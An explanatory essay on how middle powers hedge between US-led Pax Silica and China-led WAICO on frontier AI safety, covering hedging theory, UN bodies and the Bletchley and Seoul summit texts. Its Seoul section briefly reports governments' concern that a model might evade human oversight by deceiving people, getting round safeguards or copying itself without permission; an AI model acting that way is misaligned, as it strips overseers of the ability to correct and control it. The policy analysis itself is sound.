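# How hedging middle powers position themselves on frontier AI safety commitments

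## What hedging means and how to recognise it in AI safety policy

In international relations, a state hedges when it avoids siding with either of two rival powers, follows policies toward them that offset one another, and keeps a fallback in case its dealings with one of them go wrong. The word comes from finance, where a trader hedges a position by taking another that pays out if the first loses. Political scientists borrowed it in the 2000s to describe how Southeast Asian governments dealt with a rising China and a dominant United States, and have since applied it to the Gulf, Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

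Many governments now face a similar problem over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and supply-chain security, and China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. United Nations bodies, a series of AI summits and a network of government testing institutes also seek members or signatures. Most of the visible manoeuvring concerns chips, data centres and access to models. Safety rules are a separate matter, because a government may regulate strictly while buying from everybody, or make no safety commitments while relying on a single supplier.

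A middle power here is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect the rules for AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly describes countries that cannot win the AI race but still want a say in how it goes. It adds that chip manufacturing, affordable energy or a lead in regulation can raise a country's standing, alongside the usual measures of economic and military strength. In *Actively Choosing Not to Choose* (2026), Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, reserves the term for states that launch their own initiatives, turn them into lasting institutions with partners, and shape regional or world affairs through them. The looser definition suits AI better, because the United States and China both court states that would not meet Kuik's.

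Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few countries make models close to that level. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. A safety commitment is a pledge, law or institution meant to reduce severe harm from frontier AI. A deal on chips, investment or minerals is not a safety commitment, even if its text mentions trust and security.

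### Between balancing and bandwagoning

In older theories of alliance, a weaker state could respond to a rising power in two ways. It could balance, which means rejecting that power by arming and allying with a rival, or bandwagon, which means accepting the power and joining it for profit or protection. Kuik and Jamil (2024), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, report a growing consensus that hedging describes Southeast Asian policy toward China better than either term. This choice had become less clear when the Cold War ended. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, recount that many governments no longer saw any great power as an open threat, but could not tell how the United States would use its unrivalled strength or what kind of power China would become.

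Evelyn Goh supplied one of the most widely used definitions of hedging and restated it in 2016 in the Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*. In her account, states that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality cultivate a middle position that "avoids having to choose one side at the obvious expense of another". Goh calls this triangular hedging, because a step toward one great power usually harms relations with the other. A treaty ally of either power therefore cannot really hedge, because its alliance already creates duties in wartime. Her clearest examples of hedgers are Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Malaysia, for instance, publicly denied that American patrol aircraft had permission to fly from its territory, though American sources said otherwise, and in September 2015 it held a joint exercise with Chinese forces in and around the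 Malacca Straits.

A middle position is hard to observe from outside, and Kuik's main contribution was to break it into parts. *Light or Heavy Hedging*, which Kuik wrote with Rozman, sets three conditions that a hedging state must meet: it takes no side between the competing powers, it adopts measures that counteract one another, and it uses those measures to keep its gains and build a fallback. Non-alignment alone is not hedging, because a non-aligned state takes no side but need not pursue counteracting policies.

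A hedging government takes measures that counteract each other. To profit from good relations with a rising power, it trades with that power, draws it into regional institutions and defers to it on selected issues. To guard against bad relations, it also diversifies its trade, encourages other powers to stay involved, and strengthens its forces and defence ties without naming an enemy. Kuik calls states that invest a lot in political and military protection heavy hedgers, and those that invest little light hedgers. Hedging is worthwhile only when stakes and uncertainty are both high.

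Governments rarely call their own policy hedging. Kazakh officials speak of a multi-vector policy and Latin American writers of active non-alignment, and Kuik treats both as much the same behaviour under local names, so a search for "hedging" in ministers' speeches would find very little. Kuik's 2026 paper also distinguishes taking a side from taking a position. The Southeast Asian states that refuse to join a camp still take positions on issues such as sovereignty and territorial integrity. Similarly, a government that passes a strict law on frontier AI models has taken a position, but it has taken a side only if the law favours one power's developers or standards over the other's.

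Two states that face the same two rival powers may still hedge differently. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, attributes the decision to start or stop hedging largely to the international structure, and differences in how states hedge to domestic factors. In Kuik's earlier text with Rozman, the chief domestic factor is legitimacy, meaning what a ruling elite needs to be seen doing to keep its authority at home.

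### The trouble with loose definitions

In *Reassessing Hedging*, Lim and Cooper count a state as hedging only if its signals create ambiguity about how far it shares its security interests with the great powers. This ambiguity preserves the state's autonomy but means giving up some of the benefits of alignment. Almost every Asian state would qualify if trading with China and cooperating with the American navy were enough. Lim and Cooper argue that much of this behaviour forces no trade-off in a state's security choices, so it doesn't show where the state stands. Hedging is much rarer under their definition than most scholars suppose, because many Asian states have treaties with the United States or serious territorial disputes with China, and both push them toward balancing.

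Scholars do not agree on which states are hedgers. Jürgen Haacke of the London School of Economics compares the published lists in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*. Lim and Cooper name Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei. Chen and Yang, who combine threat perceptions with economic expectations, name Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Kuik classifies Vietnam as a heavy hedger, while Lim and Cooper see it as an emerging American partner. Among the recent studies, only Singapore appears on every list, and Haacke doubts that even Singapore belongs there. In a short essay for T.wai, a research institute in Turin, he points out that Singapore has for years preferred to deepen its military ties with the United States, which makes it fairly clear where it would turn in a crisis.

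Haacke argues that pure balancing and pure bandwagoning hardly ever occur. Defining hedging as everything between them therefore creates a large residual category, and the sensible question becomes "which countries are not hedging?" Chang makes the same complaint in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, which found that scholars have at one time or another described nearly every state in the Asia-Pacific as hedging, with the apparent exception of North Korea.

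Haacke argues that states hedge against risks but balance or bandwagon in response to threats. A risk is a danger that may or may not materialise, which a government weighs by likelihood and size, while a threat is imminent and well defined. To identify which response a state has chosen, Haacke looks at how its leaders describe the danger, what military capabilities it builds, and whether it leaves open whom it would side with if the worst happened. The first and third indicators apply fairly well to AI safety, but the military one has no good counterpart, because a government that hires people to test models is not arming against anyone.

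Chang also requires the ambiguity to appear within a single sector, whether military, political or economic. A state that trades with China and relies on American military guarantees has different policies in different sectors, which Chang does not count as ambiguity. Applying this rule to AI means treating supply and safety as separate sectors, which Chang does not do but the logic supports. A government that bought only American chips and signed only a Chinese-sponsored safety text might look balanced overall, but it would be one-sided in each sector.

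Most of the hedging literature concerns risks that come from states, above all great powers, which Haacke and Ciorciari distinguish from dangers such as terrorism, climate change and disease. Severe harm from frontier AI belongs at least partly in the second group. A government that funds a testing institute because it fears what the models could do is managing a technological risk, and calling this "hedging" adds nothing. The institute becomes part of a hedge only if the government also uses it to keep its options open between Washington and Beijing.

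### When hedging fails

Much of this literature treats hedging as the sensible course for a smaller state. In *When Hedging Fails*, a short book published in December 2025, Korolev asks why it sometimes ends in disaster. Korolev counts hedging as a success if the state keeps both its territory and its autonomy. It fails if the state loses territory to armed aggression, becomes dependent on one protector, or aligns with one power and loses good relations with the other. Many results lie in between, as when a government gives up some autonomy to stay safe.

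The explanation starts with what Korolev calls structural uncertainty, which depends on how unclear the great powers' capabilities are and how far they have begun to balance against each other in the region. While uncertainty is high, hedging is easy and mistakes do little harm. As the rivals start to sign defence agreements with each other's neighbours or station troops there, uncertainty falls and the pressure to choose grows. The hedger then needs protective options, such as a credible outside guarantee or a regional security arrangement. How well it copes also depends on its leaders' prudence, by which Korolev means their skill in judging the rivalry and the protection on offer. In the model, falling uncertainty harms the hedger partly through its effect on the protective options, and prudent leaders reduce the harm at each stage.

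The book's two failures are Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych. Officials in Tbilisi believed that the Russian army was too backward to invade as it did in 2008. Malaysia and Vietnam kept their territory and most of their autonomy, while the Philippines counts as only a partial success. Korolev fairly calls the five case studies plausibility probes, since he chose them for their differing outcomes and they can suggest a mechanism but not prove it.

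Chang rejects the assumption that sharper rivalry leaves less room to hedge, and says the assumption denies weaker states their agency. Kuik takes a middle view. He argues that while the rivals are at peace, they compete for smaller states' support as well as pressuring them, and smaller states can exploit that competition. He expects a state to take sides only when it faces an unmistakable threat and has a reliable ally.

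No territory is at stake in AI, so failure would mean a loss of autonomy, with a government no longer able to choose its suppliers or write its own rules. Brookings describes a June 2026 episode that shows how this could begin. A US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Countries had to wait unless they had a second supplier in place, which is a protective option in Korolev's sense.

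Brookings also discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. Under the draft, a government could not both sign Pax Silica and belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, governments would have less room to hedge over AI supply, much as Korolev predicts. The effect on safety rules is harder to guess, since a safety declaration may or may not count as duplicative.

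### Chatham House's four strategies

The best-known use of "hedging" in AI policy is narrower. Chatham House sets out four strategies for middle powers that want more control over the AI they depend on.

- Specialise: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips.
- Align: commit to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme.
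- Share: pool money, computing power and regulation with other states, as the European Union does.
- Hedge: combine suppliers from several countries, and build domestic systems only where independence is essential.

An aligned state can do little if its patron's priorities change. A hedging state needs skilled staff to make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together, and all its suppliers may become suspicious of it. Chatham House thinks hedging suits rich, technically strong countries without an urgent security threat, such as Singapore and Japan.

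Japan shows how far Chatham House's use of "hedging" is from Goh's. It relies on American chips and cloud services, adds domestic telecoms firms and Japanese-language models, and is a treaty ally of the United States. Goh would not call this hedging. Chatham House is describing procurement, and its advice covers interoperability standards, reserve funds and contracts with alternative providers. In Kuik's terms, these measures provide a fallback but do not require a country to avoid taking sides.

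None of the four strategies is a plan for making frontier AI safer. The sharing strategy does include regulation, with the EU's AI Act as one of the ways Europe builds collective capability. The same law can be both a safety commitment and a source of bargaining power, which is another reason to record what a state does about safety separately from what it does about supply.

### A test for AI safety commitments

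These arguments point to a test with two parts, position and cost. A state's position on each initiative is recorded as joined, declined or open. Joining requires a signature or ratification. Declining requires evidence of a decision, such as a public refusal or a missing signature from a government that was invited to sign by a deadline. Everything else counts as open, including observer status, promises to study the text, and silence. Silence is hard to interpret because a state may be missing from a list only because nobody invited it.

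A state is aligned if it joins one power's initiatives and declines the rival's, and non-aligned if it joins neither and does nothing more. A state may be hedging if it maintains some fallback and either joins both powers' initiatives or joins one's while keeping open the option of joining the other's.

Commitments fall into three grades according to how firmly they bind a government. The lowest is a signature alone, which a government can abandon with little more than embarrassment. The next is a funded institution, typically a body that tests models, which needs staff and a budget every year. The highest is binding law, which creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce and usually takes a legislature to undo. Grading commitments this way addresses Lim and Cooper's objection to costless behaviour. The grades don't measure safety, and a well-staffed institute may improve it more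 than a law that no one enforces.

Outside pressure can also make a position harder to maintain. At present, a government can hold American and Chinese memberships together fairly easily. If Washington sends the State Department letter, holding both would become difficult, and doing so would be much better evidence of deliberate hedging than it is today.

Following Chang's rule, we apply the test separately to supply and to safety. Estmark, an invented country, has busy ports, plenty of electricity and no chip industry. Its government signs on to the American supply coalition and says it is still studying the Chinese-led organisation. Its ministries use American cloud services and Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with a contract that lets them switch. Its parliament requires every developer of frontier models, wherever it is based, to test for dangerous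 capabilities before release, and sets fines for those that do not. Then an election brings in a government with the opposite instincts.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| American supply coalition | Joined | Joined |
| Chinese-led organisation | Left open | Declined |
| Suppliers | American and Chinese, with a contract to switch | American only, on a ten-year contract |
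| Safety declarations | Signed one that both powers support | Signed rival American and Chinese texts |
| Highest-cost safety commitment | Binding law | Signature only, after repeal of the law |
| Result on supply | Hedging | Aligned with the United States |
| Result on safety | Firm | Ambiguous, at little cost |

Before the election, Estmark hedges between suppliers but takes a firm position on safety. Afterwards, it commits to one supplier but signs both powers' safety texts and will not say whose testing standards it would follow in a dispute. Kuik might call the new safety policy a light hedge if the government kept some fallback. Lim and Cooper would probably not count it as a hedge, because signing both texts requires almost no sacrifice. An analyst who looked only at the supply rows would wrongly conclude that the old government hedged on safety and the new one was firm.

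Several countries make useful cases because they differ in which bodies they joined: Kazakhstan, Singapore, India, three founders of the Chinese-led organisation (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) and several American security partners (South Korea and the Gulf states). Kazakhstan, for instance, is in both the American coalition and the Chinese-led organisation, while Singapore joined the American coalition and has not ruled out joining the Chinese-led organisation.

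## What the United States, China and the United Nations offer

Kazakhstan can belong to both the American and the Chinese bodies partly because they serve different purposes. The United States offers a place in its supply chains and help with buying its technology. China offers membership of an intergovernmental organisation through which it hopes to shape the rules for AI. The United Nations gives every member state a forum and some scientific advice, but it has no authority over the companies that build frontier models.

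### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. Earlier American schemes dealt with minerals, chips and investment separately. Pax Silica brings these areas together, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, and ranges from mines and power supply to data centres and AI models.

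The coalition also replaced a ranking that several middle powers resented. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and put India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the second tier. All three objected to the rules, which would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme, and all three have since joined Pax Silica.

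Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the first summit: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The most complete list now has 26 countries and the European Union. The countries added since the summit are Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Italy, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Portugal, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE.

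Other counts are slightly lower. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported 24 members in June 2026, while *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, listed 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although Taiwan has taken part without signing. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, but signing it did not make them members of Pax Silica.

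Members get what the State Department calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products. According to the Atlantic Council, foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the export packages that the US Commerce Department is putting together, which is a drawback for countries with their own technology firms. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, alongside private and sovereign-wealth money. It has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system for checking and speeding up AI-related cargo, beginning in Panama.

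Little of this exists yet. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent, and found no confirmed award for the Panama project as of 17 November. Bean supports the coalition but sees few tangible results so far, including a training scheme with Stanford University. Governments that joined in 2026 gained mostly an expectation of future contracts and access.

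In return, Washington wants partners that can supply something it needs. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the UAE have energy and capital to invest. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), as published by the Australian government, the signatories also undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies", work together on investment security, and act against dumping and other non-market practices. They agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. The text does not name China, but China is plainly its target.

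The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that the European Commission had confirmed this. The same report described French critics who saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), instead presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. By the test set out earlier, joining counts only as a signature, and it concerns supply.

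### The November declaration and the warning about rival visions

On 15 November 2026 some members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) give the same list. Headlines that mention nine partners leave the United States out of the count.

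The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission expected to sign the AI supply chain security declaration within the week. Bureaucracy Times still listed only ten signatories in its 3 December article, and Kazakhstan is not among them.

The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage if stolen or transferred. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. They have not agreed on a common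 list of controlled goods or any binding limits on exports to China. The declaration still separates an inner group from the wider coalition, and the inner group includes Singapore, the country that appears on every recent list of hedgers.

Pax Silica membership may also become harder to combine with other commitments. In October 2026 the State Department said it could not trust a member that was also "substantively engaging" in efforts to promote "a competing vision for super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The statement appeared in *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. It is stronger evidence of American policy than the draft letter Reuters described in August, because the department made it publicly.

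The warning is still vague. In the passages quoted by the Associated Press, the department named no rival initiative and set no deadline or penalty. The word "substantively" also leaves an obvious loophole for a country that signs a Chinese-sponsored agreement and then does very little with it. If Washington enforces the rule, hedging states will have good reason to limit their involvement in the Chinese initiatives they join. It is unclear whether a safety text with Chinese backing would count as a competing vision, and that uncertainty alone might lead a cautious government to avoid one.

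### What the American offer contains on frontier safety

The Pax Silica Declaration imposes no safety duties on its signatories, such as testing a model, assessing how it could be misused, reporting an incident or delaying a release. The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security and support a "trusted ecosystem" of developers and vendors. The declaration mentions frontier foundation models once, in a list of technologies on which members might work together.

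The San Francisco Declaration comes a little closer to a safety commitment, because its signatories want to prevent the theft of frontier models, which could do serious harm if stolen. But they are concerned with who obtains the technology. A government could meet every commitment in the State Department's summary without knowing whether its own companies' models were dangerous.

When Helberg presented the statement on AI opportunity in June, he argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Asked about danger at the same event, he cited threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, which he said had led the United States to manage the release of its most advanced models carefully.

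American testing of frontier models takes place outside the coalition, and developers can legally refuse to take part. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions reports that some technology companies had lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period.

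Joining the Pax Silica coalition did not bring early access to the models that caused most concern. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to 12 main partners and more than 40 other organisations, most of which it did not name. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute received access and published an evaluation. The EU was offered access before it joined Pax Silica. Chatham House described the rest of the world as shut out, which at the time would have included most of the coalition's members. For a middle power worried about what frontier models can do, a good relationship with the developer or a capable testing institute was more useful than signing the coalition's supply-chain declaration.

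### WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founding agreement makes it a more formal body than Pax Silica, which has a declaration and working groups but no founding treaty.

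There are 29 founders, almost certainly including China. The ministry's wording is ambiguous because it first describes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signing and then mentions representatives of 29 countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) states more clearly that 29 countries signed, with Wang signing for China. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) is consistent with this. It lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which makes 28 and leaves one place for China.

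Twelve founders can be identified by name: China, the six that TNW names, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia and Pakistan. If China is the 29th founder, the other 17 are the 10 African states and seven more from Asia. The official announcements of the ceremony give only a handful of names, so it is difficult to say how many founders also have close ties to Washington.

Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica on 30 July, followed by Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. That brings the total to at least 37. Of the four states that Evelyn Goh considers the clearest hedgers, Brunei, Indonesia and Malaysia have now signed the Chinese-led agreement and stayed out of Pax Silica. Singapore has joined Pax Silica but has not signed the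 agreement or taken up an invitation from WAICO.

The countries examined in later sections divide as follows.

| Country | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed | Not signed | Founder |
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Invited, undecided |
| India | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Brazil | Not signed | Not signed | Founder |
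| Indonesia | Not signed | Not signed | Founder |
| Malaysia | Not signed | Not signed | Founder |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Not among the named signatories |
| UAE | Signed | Signed | Not among the named signatories |
| Qatar | Signed | Signed | Not among the named signatories |

The benefits of joining WAICO are also mostly expectations. The Associated Press reports that Kazakhstan hopes for a voice in setting regional and global standards. Poorer countries may be more interested in cheap models and training. At a UN meeting in July, Chinese representatives presented China's low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads with Southeast Asian countries" by helping them build their AI skills and capacity. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries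 that have no part in the G7's discussions or the EU's AI Act.

Members' obligations are much harder to establish, because the official announcements contain nothing about voting, budget contributions or members' duties. These details will determine how far the organisation serves Chinese policy. With equal votes and a shared budget, the African and Asian members could outvote China whenever they agreed. If China funds most of the work and supplies most of the staff, it will have a great deal of influence whatever the voting rules. Signing therefore suits a hedging government, which can claim a founding seat now and assess the obligations later.

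Beijing has not publicly asked members to leave American initiatives. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and after the San Francisco signing China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive circles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the difference in tone arises because China needs to win over third countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies. China's openness may therefore reflect its present position and might not last if WAICO grew.

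The official summaries of the agreement address frontier safety only by including the word "safe" in its aims. They do not mention testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities or a procedure for incidents. WAICO has a wider remit than Pax Silica and could develop such rules. Until it does, signing the agreement shows that a government is interested in AI governance but is little evidence of whether it will restrain a dangerous model.

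### The United Nations

The UN's offer is open to the most countries and requires the least of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All 193 member states can take part in the Dialogue, whatever other groups they belong to, so attending does not show which side a government favours.

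Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and plan to hold the next in New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers compare policies and discuss common approaches there, but they do not negotiate a treaty. The United States and China disagreed at the first meeting. American representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's summary of a Reuters report, while China promoted its open-source models. Neither argument addressed how to test a frontier model.

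The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and report once a year. Their mandate excludes military uses, and they may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its reports are still useful to governments with few specialists of their own, which would otherwise depend heavily on American or Chinese accounts of what AI models can do.

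The UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI capacity that July. Both passed without a vote, so governments did not have to take a recorded position. Middle powers could support both texts without giving anything up, and the record does not show which they preferred.

The United States did, however, object to the appointment of the scientific panel in February 2026. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE therefore each voted in favour or did not vote. None of them publicly backed the United States, although several were already in Pax Silica or about to join it.

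Support for the panel is limited evidence that a country can align with the United States on supply and differ from it on governance. The panel cannot regulate anyone, so supporting it did not require countries to change their laws and put no chip shipments at obvious risk. Most of the states in favour were also backing a UN process that they had agreed to six months earlier.

Unlike the other two bodies, the Security Council can impose duties on every member state under the UN Charter if it finds a threat to international peace. It took up AI at a meeting on 23 September 2026, but it could adopt binding rules on frontier AI only if neither the United States nor China vetoed them. None of the nine countries in the table held a seat in 2026, so they could ask to speak at Council meetings but could not vote.

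### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The two powers have also begun to discuss AI bilaterally. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to reopen an intergovernmental dialogue on AI safety that had stopped in 2024. In July, officials were still preparing for the first session. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

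The presidents discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what they would be. The Chinese account, described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that both countries should keep AI under human control. These are statements of intent, and neither government has published a testing standard or a limit on development resulting from the talks.

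Middle powers are not part of the talks between the United States and China, though the outcome matters a lot to them. A shared American and Chinese safety standard would make their position easier, because they could adopt it without offending either side, but they would have had no say in its contents. If the talks fail, governments that want common rules must either choose between the two powers' approaches or write their own, as the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) did in November without either superpower.

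Chatham House recommends that middle powers prepare for the second possibility by sharing information about threats and negotiating as a group with the large AI companies. It also suggests that Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could host private channels for use in an AI-related cyber crisis, in case the official talks between Washington and Beijing stall.

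## The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China have both signed declarations at a series of AI summits held at Bletchley in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Each summit produced a text with a public list of supporters, so together the four show what middle powers will sign. The list grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi. Over the same period, references to catastrophic harm disappeared from the texts, followed by the word "safety".

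None of the four declarations is legally binding. By the grades set out earlier they are all signatures, the cheapest kind of commitment.

### Bletchley

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and expected the danger to come from misuse or from losing control of systems that do not do what people intend. The United States and China signed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

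The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and other measures. It also encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments that signed it promised to study the risks together, write risk-based national policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no standard that a model must pass and no deadline for testing, so a company could release an untested model without breaching it.

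A smaller group discussed testing separately on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE supported the main declaration but were not in this group.

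Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of them had still not given the institute access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They also issued a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

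The ministerial statement is the most specific of the four main texts about risks. The ministers recognised that a model might give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They accepted an "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations of domestically developed models that could pose severe risks. Their safety institutes would share test data and work on common testing guidelines.

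The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* presented this as a commitment to shared limits. The ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, which is weaker than the headline. The Paris statement, nine months later, contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan.

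One fewer country signed this more demanding text than signed Bletchley's. Brazil, China and Ireland dropped off the list, and Mexico and New Zealand joined it. Ireland's absence means little because the EU signed. China's matters more because the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) confirms that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions. Their attendance does not prove that the hosts asked China to sign, so China's position counts as open, as does Brazil's.

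### The company pledge made at Seoul

The strongest promises at Seoul came from companies. On the opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Six of the 16 are based in middle powers:

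- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

Nine of the others are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

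The pledge has eight parts. Under the first four, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, monitors how close the model is to that level, and explains which safeguards would keep the risk below it. If no safeguard can, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other four parts cover continued investment in these methods, internal responsibility, public reporting and the role of outsiders in checking the company's work. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

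On paper, this goes well beyond anything governments accepted for themselves. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It uses outside evaluators "as appropriate", and it may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. The text contains no penalty for a company that ignores it.

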